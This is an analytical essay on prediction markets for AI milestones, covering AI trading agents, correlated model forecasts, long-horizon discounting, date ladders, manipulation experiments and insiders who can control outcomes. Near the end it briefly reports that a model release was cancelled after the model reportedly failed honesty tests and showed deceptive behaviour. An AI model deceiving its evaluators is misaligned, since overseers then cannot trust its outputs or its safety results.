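Who trades may matter more. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a study of real prediction markets that used Hanson's logarithmic rule, in which Bossaerts and colleagues identified informed traders from their trading alone. Informed traders were a small minority, but markets that included them forecast better than those that did not.

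*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades worth $61 billion, finds larger forecasting errors in markets with more "toxic" order flow, the lopsided buying or selling that usually indicates informed traders. Perhaps market makers withdraw when they suspect that others know more, or perhaps uncertain events attract both lopsided trading and bad forecasts. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

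The evidence suggests that more trading volume would improve the forecast from an AI contract that runs for a year, but it gives no reason to think that another million dollars would improve the forecast from a contract on Friday's rankings.

### AI programs as cheap traders

Programs that run on language models could help with thin markets, since they can read the rules and public evidence for thousands of contracts at little cost. For example, such a program might have detected that the Millennium Prize contract selling for 13 cents had almost no chance of paying out under Clay's rules, or made the nine trades needed to bet on an unlisted coding champion. It can't supply private information unless its owner has some and shares it.

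These programs have become good forecasters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. The Asterisk writer, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, says the company's programs beat most human traders on a play-money market in 2024, using models that now look primitive.

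Automated traders can struggle to make money on prediction markets. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its stake. On Polymarket, where the models could choose their own markets, they lost an average of only 1.1%, but over a period half as long. The models that did more research did no better. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past Kalshi trading and found that simple programs can lose money through fees and bets that settle against them.

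A forecaster can be accurate and still lose money, because profit requires being more accurate than the market price by enough to cover trading costs. The six models lost about $13,600 on Kalshi, roughly twice what a sponsor would risk with *b* = $10,000. Apart from fees, that money went to the traders on the other side. Careless AI traders are the noise traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, and their losses can help pay for other people's research.

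Galanis tested whether AI traders can learn from one another's trades. Teams of three AI agents received different private facts and traded under the logarithmic market scoring rule in 4,076 markets. Every contract was separable, so in theory the price should always have reached the right answer. When the contract paid if at least two of three facts were true, the typical market price implied a probability of almost 1 for the correct outcome. When the contract required all three facts to be true, and they were, the probability was 0.73.

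In the hardest version, the contract paid if exactly two facts were true, and each agent knew every fact except one. All three were true, so the contract was worthless. The agents could have found this out as follows:

1. The first agent knows that B and C are true. The contract pays only if A is false, so the agent sets the price at 50 cents. Had B and C both been false, it would have set the price at zero, so everyone learns that at least one of them is true.
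2. The second agent knows that A and C are true, and also chooses 50 cents. If C had been false, B would have had to be true, and the price would have gone to $1 or zero. Everyone can now infer that C is true.
3. The third agent already knows that A and B are true, so it moves the price to zero.

The typical market ended at 50 cents, no better than a coin toss. Humans also struggle with more than two steps of this kind of reasoning. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, though they were less often confidently wrong.

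Splitting a question such as "exactly one laboratory releases a model" into one contract per laboratory also spares AI traders reasoning that they do badly.

### When the traders share a mind

A hundred AI traders may add little more information than one if they run on similar models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Most of the leading models gave very similar probabilities. The best set of five forecasts to average never came from a single model.

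The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average, so averaging identical forecasts doesn't reduce the error. If two forecasters say 50% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Both forecasts are 20 percentage points from their average of 70%, so the squared error of the average forecast is 0.13 minus 0.04, or 0.09.

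Aitchison and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone but the hardest to replace in a group. Leaving it out lowered the group's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores zero and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could substitute for the other. These differences are small and the sample is modest, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the figures.

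If the errors of any two AI traders have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100 of their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 20%, the same as averaging 1.25 independent forecasts. Someone who sees 100 accounts trading at 60 cents could easily mistake that for agreement among many independent forecasters.

In an order book, such a group can hold the price at its shared estimate for as long as its money lasts. The same can happen under the logarithmic rule. Suppose the models all think an event has a 50% chance. An engineer who knows it will happen buys until the price reaches 95 cents. Traders who consider what she might know will leave the price there. Copies of one model that trust only their own estimate will sell until it is back at 50 cents, losing $6,419 to her each time if *b* = $10,000. She can profit by repeating the trade, but the public will keep seeing a price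 of about 50 cents until the copies run out of money.

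## Contracts that pay out years from now

Under Hanson's rule with *b* = $10,000, a trader who moves the price from 50 to 90 cents puts up $16,094 and expects to make $3,681. That is an excellent return if the contract settles next week. If it settles in five years, she would earn $4,447 by investing the money at 5% a year instead, so she does better by leaving the price alone. Questions about AI timelines often run for years, so their prices can stay wrong even when traders know it.

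### Prices nobody gains by correcting

Suppose everyone knows that an AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Money invested at 5% a year grows by a factor of 1.05⁵, or about 1.276, in five years. A "yes" contract pays 10 cents on average, so it beats the investment only if it costs less than 10/1.276, or about 8 cents. A "no" contract pays 90 cents on average, so it has to cost less than about 71 cents, which means "yes" has to cost more than about 29 cents. If "yes" costs between 8 and 29 cents, neither contract is worth buying.

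More generally, if the chance is *q* and money elsewhere grows by a factor of *G* before settlement, the price can be anywhere from *q*/*G* to 1 − (1 − *q*)/*G*. The width of that range is 1 − 1/*G*, whatever the chance. A "yes" and a "no" together always cost $1, because the exchange holds a full dollar to cover the payout. But a dollar paid in five years is worth only 78 cents today to someone who can earn 5% a year, and the 22-cent difference is the width of the range.

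The range is lopsided for unlikely events. In the example, the price can be only about 2 cents too low but more than 19 cents too high. Enthusiasts can therefore push the price of an unlikely event up to 25 cents, and nobody has a reason to push it back down.

Long waits also make it harder for private information to affect the price. If the price is 15 cents, an engineer who has seen results that raise her estimate from 10% to 18% still won't trade, because buying is worthwhile only below 14 cents. People with better alternatives are even less likely to trade. Someone who expects 10% a year from shares wouldn't trade at any price between 6 and 44 cents, and people who expect AI to advance quickly may well hold shares that they think will return more than that.

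### How large the distortion is in practice

For months, "no" cost about 96 cents on Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) use this contract to argue that a price is a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Buying "no" at 96 cents returned about 4.2%, roughly what a savings account pays, so the price is consistent with traders being nearly certain of "no". The formula can't hold for both sides, because their prices add up to $1. Discounting the likely side raises the price of the unlikely one, which is why "yes" cost 4 cents.

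One study estimated the return that Polymarket traders demand by looking at contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The return averaged between about 3% and 7% a year, depending on which contracts were the benchmark for certainty. Favourites on Polymarket won more often than their prices implied, and the gap was larger for contracts with more time left. Adjusting prices for the return traders demand removed between 48% and 88% of that increase. However, the sample left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining favourites look safer than they seemed at the time.

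*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews earlier evidence, including Page and Clemen's (2013) study of more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. When a contract had more than 100 days to run, prices near 20 and 80 cents were 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50.

Maresca's own experiment found a much smaller effect. Ten AI agents with $10,000 each traded a contract whose true chance of paying out was either 5% or 95%. Each agent had seen 200 random draws made with that chance, and could also put money in a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away added only 0.72 points to the error in the price, though theory predicted about six. But the longer wait cut the share of the agents' wealth in the market from 75% to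 17%.

I don't find the small error very reassuring. The agents all had excellent evidence about the same number, so a few trades were enough to set a good price. Traders have poor evidence about the arrival of AGI and disagree about it, so a market that most of the money has left is less likely to price it well.

### Interest on stakes

An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, at 4.05%, and now pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250. The table shows the effect on a contract for an event with a true chance of 10%, for a trader who could earn 5% elsewhere and whose position stays worth roughly what she paid.

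| Years to run | Prices nobody corrects, no interest | Prices nobody corrects, 3.50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 to 14.3 cents | 9.9 to 11.3 cents |
| 5 | 7.8 to 29.5 cents | 9.2 to 17.3 cents |
| 10 | 6.1 to 44.7 cents | 8.2 to 26.1 cents |

If her best alternative also paid 3.50%, the range would shrink to nothing.

Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only on a short list of events. The list it published in March 2026 had thirteen events, all political, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027. None is about AI, so a five-year AI contract on Polymarket has the full 22-cent range.

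Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* compares two prices for the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, 10.5% on Polymarket and 8.5% on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price was right, buying a "no" share on Polymarket would gain 2 cents on average, but tying up 89.5 cents for nine months would cost nearly 3 cents in lost interest.

In Maresca's simulation, paying interest at the safe rate removed about 83% of the error that the longer wait had caused and raised the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The interest that exchanges pay is less generous than a savings account's because it is based on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest on $250, not $500, if the price falls to 25 cents.

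Paying interest only on selected contracts could also hurt the others. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader can hold both "yes" and "no" on a contract that earns the reward and collect 4% a year almost without risk, so she may demand a higher return from an AI contract that pays no interest. They do not see this effect clearly in recent data. Extending the reward to long-running AI contracts looks like an easy improvement, since an exchange or a sponsor knows roughly what it will cost. On $100,000 of open positions, 4% is $4,000 a year.

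### Reading a date ladder

Exchanges usually turn a timeline question into a date ladder, which shows traders' views on when an event will happen as well as whether it will. Kalshi has one on P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. In late November 2026, the "before 2027" contract stood at 16% and the "before 2028" contract at a little over 50%.

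If we take the second figure as 50%, the chance as seen from November that the answer comes during 2027 is 50 − 16 = 34%. There is an 84% chance that 2026 ends without an answer, and if it does, the chance for 2027 rises to 34/84, or about 40%. The same calculation works for every step of a ladder, and it gives conditional chances that can't be read directly from the prices.

The next Millennium Prize has a ladder too, and Solflare recorded its prices in June 2026:

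| Deadline | Price | Chance in the latest interval | Chance in that interval if no award comes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3 cents | 3% | 3% |
| Before 2028 | 13 cents | 10% | 10% |
| Before 2029 | 33 cents | 20% | 23% |
| Before 2030 | 38 cents | 5% | 7% |
| Before 2035 | 58 cents | 20% | 32%, or about 7% a year |

The prices rise fairly smoothly, but the last column jumps to 23% for 2028 and drops back to 7% for 2029. Probably nobody had compared the contracts with each other. Under Clay's two-year rule, an award in 2028 requires a proof published in a journal by the end of 2026. Traders might have expected a proof that soon, but it is hard to see why they would then expect proofs published in 2027 to lead to so few awards in 2029.

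Small price errors can greatly change the result of such calculations. If the 33-cent and 38-cent prices could each be off by 2 cents, the chance for 2029 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 13%.

Prices in a ladder should never fall as the deadline gets later. If "before 2029" cost 50 cents and "before 2030" cost 45, a trader could buy "no" on the first and "yes" on the second for 95 cents and be sure of at least $1 by January 2029. With two years to wait, that is a return of only 2.6% a year, so even an inconsistency this clear could persist on an exchange that pays no interest.

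Betting on a single interval of a ladder also takes more money than the bettor puts at risk. In June, someone who expected an award in 2028 could have bought "yes" on "before 2029" for 33 cents and "no" on "before 2028" for 87. The pair would have cost $1.20 and paid $2 if the award came in 2028 and $1 otherwise. She would have risked only 20 cents but had to tie up another dollar.

Separate contracts on each interval avoid this, and traders can still bet that something will happen before a date by buying every interval up to it. Polymarket makes these contracts cheaper still by letting someone who holds "no" on several outcomes, only one of which can happen, exchange them for cash and "yes" contracts on the rest. A trader who doubts that AGI will arrive in 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030 could buy "no" on all four, get $3 back at once and keep one "yes" on "2031 or later, or never". Gebele and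 Matthes found that near-certain contracts in such groups trade closer to $1, and that larger groups usually do better.

### A week of trading on P versus NP

Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) recounts how attention turned to P versus NP almost immediately after the Riemann proof of 20 November. In October, AI models had refuted a stronger form of the belief that P and NP differ, and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams said that computer scientists should take P = NP a little more seriously. Most researchers still expect that P and NP differ.

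Within a week, Kalshi's "before 2028" price went from 5% to over 50%. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction. He had no strong view on the new "before 2028" price, but thought 16% was too high for a verified answer in the 37 days left in the year. He wrote that the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 "make no sense and are too low".

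The calculation for intervals makes his point clearer. If the 40% chance for 2027 also applied to each later year, "before 2029" would be worth about 70 cents, "before 2030" about 82 and "before 2035" about 99. The chance per year could reasonably fall, because a problem that survives several years of strong AI is probably harder than it looked. The chance could also be highest right away, if somebody already has a proof and is about to announce it. That would help explain why traders saw a 16% chance in 37 days, a rate equivalent to 82% over a full year, but only a 40% chance for 2027. In both cases, though, the chance would have to fall steeply to justify much lower prices for the later dates.

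Discounting explains little of this. "Yes" pays as soon as the event happens, so only "no" buyers must wait for the deadline. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer before 2035, and expects it within two years, should pay about 87 cents on Kalshi even if she could earn 5% elsewhere. Traders probably rushed to the near dates and neglected the far ones. Mowshowitz did not know the market existed until he read about the jump.

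It is also hard to tell whether the jump reflected private information, because the Riemann proof was public and public excitement could have produced the same rise. The writer Patrick McKenzie, whose post alerted Mowshowitz, did not trade, partly because he doubted that his own "whisper network" was better than the buyers'.

### Extinction

Some outcomes change what the winnings are worth. If P equals NP and someone finds a practical algorithm, it could leave the systems behind banks and cryptocurrencies open to attack, so the event that makes "yes" pay could damage the institutions that owe the money.

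A contract on human extinction by 2031 is the extreme case, because it pays "yes" holders only if nobody is alive to collect. "Yes" is therefore worthless even to someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely. "No" buyers win in every future in which they can spend the money. If traders gave up no return by waiting, the price of "yes" would be zero at any level of risk. With five years to run, no interest on the contract and 5% available elsewhere, it could be anywhere from zero to 22 cents, and would reflect the interest rate and the buyers' enthusiasm.

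Forecasting platforms have a milder version of the problem. Forecasters can't lose points for calling extinction impossible, because nobody would be left to score if it happened. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone answering for Metaculus said that it encourages forecasters to state their true beliefs on such questions, and it has little else to rely on.

In a bet on whether AI will end the world, the person who doubts it can pay the other in advance, while the money is still useful. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

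The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so its odds don't imply that they put the chance of doom near 50%. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, he would break even when the chance of doom is 35%. If he could earn 5%, he would break even at about 6%. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030. An exchange would normally remove that risk by asking Yudkowsky to deposit the $200 at the start, but then he would have no extra money to spend before the world ended, and so no reason to bet.

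### Extreme growth

AGI could also make money less valuable by making people rich. Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI by some date at 50%, expects to be ten times richer if it arrives, and would then value an extra dollar a tenth as much. She would pay at most about 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by that date, because she would win the money when it is worth least to her.

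A translator who expects AGI to take her job might value a dollar twice as much if AGI arrives as if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she would pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives. The price therefore depends on whether people like her trade more than people who would value money less after AGI, so it is hard to know whether the price overstates or understates the probability, let alone by how much. The problem is small for a contract on next month's model release and grows with the importance of the event.

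### Interest rates as a forecast

Economists have proposed inferring AI timelines from the much larger market for long-term loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Either expectation makes lenders scarce, which should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

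The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* the yearly chance of extinction, *g* the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *ρ* = 1%, *γ* = 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10% a year, it would be 11%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%.

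Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. They took this to mean either that transformative AI was unlikely in that time or that markets were badly underestimating it.

Forecasts based on interest rates avoid some of the problems with long-term contracts. Bonds pay interest, so holding one for years costs little. Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to agree, well before AGI or extinction. The prospect of either a good or a bad outcome moves rates in the same direction, so rates can reflect a risk that an extinction contract cannot.

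The link between growth and interest rates is open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly produced more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them, as the argument assumes. But if it produced things money can't buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, people might want to save for them.

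It is also doubtful that people who expect extinction would save less. They may still plan for the futures in which they survive, because their savings matter only in those. Few people seem to borrow heavily because they expect the world to end.

Even if the formula is right, the interest rate reflects the beliefs of large lenders and borrowers. An engineer with a surprising result and $100,000 can greatly change the price of a thinly traded contract, but not the price of government debt. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that most investors did not expect transformative AI soon, but much weaker evidence of what people at the laboratories knew. Government borrowing and central banks also move long-term rates, so it is hard to attribute a rise to AI.

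### Getting paid sooner

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to trade on something that happens earlier. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the range of prices at which neither side of a three-month contract beats that return is only about 1 cent wide. An organiser who cares about the automation of research in the 2030s could list quarterly contracts on test scores or computing power, and traders could reuse their money each quarter.

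It is hard to know what the indicators imply. Two people may agree on next quarter's score and still disagree completely about 2035, because they disagree about whether the tests measure what matters. Short contracts settle the score but leave readers to make their own judgment about 2035. An indicator can also arrive with little warning, as the Riemann proof did when Metaculus forecasters still expected it around 2035.

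Traders can also sell a long-term contract before it settles. *Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a prediction system covering the decades to 2050, relies on this so that forecasters need not hold their positions until then. It compares such claims with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. As a futures contract expires, its price has to meet the market price of the thing itself. In 2030, nothing similar pulls the price of a claim about 2050 towards the truth, so noise and mood can dominate the price for years.

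Selling early works well for traders whose knowledge will soon be public. An engineer who knows that her laboratory will announce a striking result in March can buy "AGI before 2035" at 20 cents in January and sell at 30 in April, if the announcement convinces other people. Her purchase also raises the price two months before the news. Someone who is right for reasons that others will not accept until 2034 cannot profit this way until then.

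An exchange could build this into a contract that pays according to a later price or forecast. For example, it could pay $1 if the "AGI before 2035" price is above 40 cents at the end of June. Such a contract rewards traders for predicting what other people will think, so the price can get stuck at a wrong level, as in a market that settles on its own final price. If the contract used a later Metaculus forecast instead, traders would be betting partly on how slowly forecasters revise, because many do not keep their numbers up to date, as Mowshowitz notes.

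Lastly, an exchange can offer margin trading, in which a trader deposits part of the stake and owes the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reported in March that a Kalshi affiliate had obtained the licence, but that Kalshi still needed its regulator to approve changes to its rules. If traders had to deposit only a fifth of the stake and paid no interest on the rest, the range in the five-year example would shrink from about 8–29 cents to about 9.5–15 cents. If they had to borrow the rest at 5%, the range would not shrink.

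Small deposits are dangerous on questions whose prices can change overnight. A trader who held "no" at 95 cents on whether P versus NP would be solved before 2028 would have deposited 19 cents. When the price of "yes" passed 50 cents a week later, she would have lost at least 45 cents, and the exchange would have had to recover at least 26 cents from her or cover it itself.

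## Manipulating the price and controlling the outcome

Some people have more to gain from a contract's price than from its payout. An investor who has bet against chip makers' shares might buy "yes" contracts at a loss so that news sites report a high chance that a laboratory will stop training models. Her purchases make the price wrong, at least for a while. Other people can change the event itself. An executive who holds "no" contracts on a model launch can postpone the launch. Comparing prices with outcomes won't expose the executive, because the delay makes "no" the correct answer.

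### Why a manipulator can help

Suppose the evidence supports a price of 30 cents for a contract that trades under Hanson's rule with *b* = $10,000. The investor pushes the price to 50 cents by buying 8,473 contracts for $3,365. The contracts will pay $2,542 on average, so the investor expects to lose $823. A trader who knows that 30 cents is right can buy "no" until the price returns to 30 cents, for an expected gain of $823. The trader can profit again if the investor tries again the next day, so the investor is in effect paying people to know the right price, as a sponsor would.

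*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this with a manipulator who wants the price near some target and other traders who are unsure what the target is. Those traders allow for the push they expect on average, so a predictable bias doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part draws in informed traders, as noise does in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Noise leaves the price exactly as informative as before in their model, but in Hanson and Oprea's, greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average.

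This works only if other traders recognise the investor's purchase as manipulation. If they think the investor has new information, they will raise their own estimates and leave the price at 50 cents. Ana and Ben pooled what they knew by learning from each other's trades, but learning this way also makes people easy to fool. Traders who ignored one another's purchases would be much harder to mislead, but they would also learn nothing from the purchases of an engineer who had seen the results.

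They also need money they can spare, because undoing the push takes $5,108, which stays in the contract until it settles. If settlement is five years away, the exchange pays no interest, and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, she should stop buying when the price has fallen to about 45 cents. Most of the distortion would remain even though she knows the right answer.

Timing matters too. If a journalist quotes the price an hour after the push, a correction the next morning comes too late.

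### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some of the traders in an experimental market a bonus that depended on the median price, and the other traders knew about it. The manipulators bid too much, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and prices were no less accurate. People usually cite this result to show that manipulation fails. However, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that single-asset markets of this kind did not fully pool traders' information even without manipulators, so manipulation had less accuracy to reduce.

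They therefore used Plott and Sunder's three states and clues with a separate contract for each state, which does pool information well. In each of 196 markets, eight students traded for two minutes while four others, the managers, watched the prices. The managers then voted on a policy. A policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and a safe option paid 100. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for a state that the manipulators knew was false.

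Suppose the state is Y, so four traders know that it is not X and the other four know that it is not Z. The two manipulators are in the first group but buy X anyway. Z soon looks cheap, because the second group knows it is worthless and the manipulators are not buying it. The two honest traders who share the manipulators' clue can work out from this that the state is Y, so they buy Y. The remaining four see two traders eagerly buying X and two buying Y just as eagerly, and cannot tell which pair is honest.

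Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in more than 90% of markets. With them, this fell to 75% when everybody knew that manipulators were present, and to 68% when everybody else knew only that there was an even chance they were. The manipulators earned 605 and 667 units on average in the two cases, compared with the 250 they would have earned if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

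The effect on the managers was worse than the effect on prices. If they had always voted for the state with the highest price, they would have earned about 200 units a round when it was right 75% of the time and about 144 when it was right 68% of the time. But they earned less than the 100 units that the safe option guaranteed, because they often ignored the prices or voted against them. Suspicion alone also reduced earnings. In rounds with no manipulators, managers who could not rule them out gave up 37% of what the right policy could have earned them.

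*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) also found that manipulators could succeed. People who only watched the market had to bet money on their own forecasts. The prices improved these forecasts when there were no manipulators, but manipulators made the prices uninformative, and inexperienced forecasters then did worse than random guessing.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Each trader in the Choo experiment had two minutes to act and began with 200 units of cash, a fifth of what a manipulator could win by misleading the managers, so honest traders could not outspend the manipulators or wait for them to run out of money. A contract with a few dozen traders and a politically useful price looks more like that experiment than like the market in Hanson and Oprea's model, where informed traders can always enter if it is profitable.

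### Pushing 817 real markets

Laboratory markets last minutes, but in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied what happens over weeks. Between December 2023 and April 2024, in each of 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, they randomly chose to buy "yes" until the price rose by five percentage points, buy "no" until it fell by five, or do nothing. They skipped markets with fewer than ten traders and any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move, an amount users could convert into a $2 charitable donation.

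Right after the trades, prices in the "yes" group were ten points higher than in the "no" group, relative to where they had started. The gap then closed slowly:

| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders did push back, as the theory says, but mostly in the first week.

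Markets with more traders recovered faster. In a week, traders undid 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. When Metaculus had the same question, traders could check the price against an outside forecast, and they undid 47% of the push, compared with 23% in other markets, though that difference is only weakly significant. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, 63% of the push remained after a week.

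Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest why the recovery is incomplete. Traders with limited money and different opinions move the price back only part of the way, and less far if they also treat the price as evidence. When simulated traders simply adopted the price as their belief, it did not move back.

Manifold's users trade mostly for charity and reputation, but Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Each push moved the price four points and cost $15.72 on average. The results were broadly similar, although Manifold closed these markets within a week or so of the last trades. The pushes in both experiments were small enough to look plausible. A jump from 10 to 60 cents would attract more attention and might not last. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out questions that would not settle within about two years, because these may be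 easier to manipulate. Many questions about AI timelines take longer than that to settle.

### Thin prices in the news

In *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, an article of 10 October 2026, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. called the figure "far too high" for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore, because it came from people with real money at risk, but did not say how much money.

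Sometimes moving a price takes almost no money. On 5 September, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) showed a 74% chance that OpenAI would release such a model by the end of the year, after $1 of trading. It also showed 29% for the end of October, on which nobody had traded, so that number can only have come from standing offers. Someone who wanted a different number could have posted different offers, which cost nothing unless somebody accepts them.

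If an investor has bet $1 million on a fall in chip shares and a news story takes 1% off their price, she makes $10,000. An expected loss of $823 for pushing a contract from 30 to 50 cents is small by comparison. Hanson and Oprea's argument requires somebody to notice the manipulation and trade against it before the story runs, and there may be nobody to do so in a contract with only a few dollars in it.

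*When Predictions Become News*, an essay about election markets, acknowledges that successful manipulation is rare and that there is little evidence it affects voters. It predicts that people will try anyway, and argues that the resulting accusations could do more damage than the false price. The Choo experiment, in which managers did worse because of their suspicion, is some evidence for this. A regulator who learns that one AI price was manipulated may start ignoring the accurate ones too.

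An easy remedy is to publish, next to every price, how many dollars it would take to move it five points. Manifold already shows traders how far their own purchase will move the price. A newspaper would probably not print a price of 74% if it also had to report that $20 would raise it to 79%.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI disclosed on 1 August 2026 that it had an internal model called Astra, its next major one. By 14 August, people had traded $161,418 on Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), with these prices:

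| Released by | Price | Traded | Chance in the latest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1 cent | $63,225 | 1% |
| 31 August | 13 cents | $46,116 | 12% |
| 15 September | 40 cents | $13,473 | 27% |
| 30 September | 78 cents | $27,965 | 38% |
| 31 October | 89 cents | $10,639 | 11% |

OpenAI could have made any of these contracts pay. When reports came out that it had paused the release for cybersecurity testing, the price of a related Polymarket contract on a release by the end of August plunged. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that on 2 September, Kalshi's contract on a release of Astra before October stood at 98 to 99 cents, while its contract on a release of "GPT-6" before October stood at 87 to 89. The difference was the chance that OpenAI would call the model something else. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) reports that the rollout began the next day with a limited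 set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

Polymarket opened its contract on version 6.1 or higher on 4 September. The next day, its prices of 29 cents for October and 74 cents for December implied a 45% chance of a release in November or December. At the end of September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, says the model failed tests of honesty, among others. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that it fell short of safety standards.

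After the cancellation, OpenAI released no replacement by 31 October, so the October "yes" paid nothing. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, and this satisfies the December contract because the rules accept any Astra model numbered 6.1 or above. Someone who learned in mid-September that 6.1 was failing its tests, and could still trade at the 5 September prices, would have made 29 cents on each October "no". They would have lost the full 26 cents on each December "no", because OpenAI also decided how soon to release a successor and what to call it.

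Nothing suggests that OpenAI's decision was related to these contracts. A flagship model is worth far more to its maker than anyone could win in a market of this size. The risk lies in smaller decisions, such as whether to launch on September 30 or October 1, or whether to use the name "GPT-6" in the announcement. These cost the company little or nothing but could earn the employee who makes them thousands of dollars.

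### What changing the outcome is worth

Suppose an employee whose approval a launch needs buys 20,000 "no" contracts on a release by 30 September, at 22 cents each, for $4,400. If she approves the launch, she loses her stake. If she finds a reason to delay it to 1 October, she receives $20,000. The delay is worth $20,000 to her, regardless of what she paid for the contracts. If her objection would only raise the chance of a delay from 22% to 60%, it is worth 38% of $20,000, or $7,600. In general, when each contract pays $1, her expected gain from interfering is the number of contracts she holds times the change in probability she can cause.

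A position limit caps the first of those numbers. If nobody may hold more than 5,000 contracts, she can gain at most $5,000 from the delay and $1,900 from the objection, which may not be enough to justify risking a career at an AI laboratory.

Limiting the number of contracts each person can hold protects much better against someone who can control the outcome than limiting the money each person can spend. The unlikely side is always cheaper, so a spending limit lets that person buy more contracts on it. PredictIt's old limit of $850 per person would have bought 3,863 contracts at 22 cents. At 2 cents, it would have bought 42,500 contracts, which would have paid $42,500 if the buyer made the near-impossible event happen.

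A subsidy creates the same temptation. Under Hanson's rule with *b* = $10,000 and a price of 10 cents, someone who controls the outcome and has enough cash can make nearly $23,026 by buying "yes" and making the event happen, but only $1,054 by buying "no" and preventing it. The rule pays more for surprising information because such information is more valuable, but it pays just as much when the trader caused the surprise.

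### How many people can change the result

Some people can make a contract pay, and others can stop it from paying. They are often different people:

| Contract | Who can make it pay | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A named company declares AGI by a date | Its leaders | Its leaders |
| A named model is out by a date | Its maker's leaders, once the model works | The leaders, or anyone whose approval the launch needs |
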